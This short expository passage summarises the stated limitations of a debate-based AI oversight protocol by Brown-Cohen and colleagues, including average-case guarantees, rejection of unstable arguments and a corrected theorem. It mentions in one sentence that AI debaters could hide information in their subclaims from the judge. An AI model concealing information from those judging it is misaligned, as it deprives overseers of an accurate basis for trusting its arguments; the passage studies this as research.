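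Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their guarantee is about average rewards, so the judge may pick the wrong side in an individual debate. Their protocol also rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which limits its usefulness but not its safety. It does not address systematic errors in human judgement or the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. The corrected version limits the probability of error in each subclaim separately.
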